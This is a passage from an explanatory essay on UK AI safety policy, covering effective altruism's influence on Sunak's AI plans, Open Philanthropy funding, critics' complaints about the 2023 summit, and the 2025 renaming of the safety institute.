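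Journalists took up the subject once the government began spending money. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people connected with effective altruism, the movement from which several of these organisations had grown, had gained considerable influence over Sunak's AI plans. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how philanthropic grants, online forums, prizes and career advice created a close community of AI safety researchers. Such a community can train experts quickly, but its members may also cite and recommend one another so often that a minister mistakes their agreement for independent support.

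This worry has some basis, because Open Philanthropy funded three of these organisations and also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some critics suspected that talk of extinction suited the leading AI companies because it made their products seem powerful and might lead to rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The record on lobbying is mixed, since the researchers also proposed outside audits and incident reports, which companies generally find inconvenient. A shared funder is a reason to look for independent support, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, who did not owe their reputations to Open Philanthropy, were giving similar warnings.

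Before Sunak's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed a letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They complained that workers and communities already affected by AI had almost no say, while a few companies had a lot.

The government replied that the new institute would study all kinds of risk, from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of people losing control of AI. The taskforce had announced the recruitment of Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known researcher on algorithmic bias, at the same time as Leung's. But when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. They announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. This made the critics' complaint about priorities harder to dismiss, although none of the Oxford and Cambridge reports had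 recommended that the government stop studying bias.
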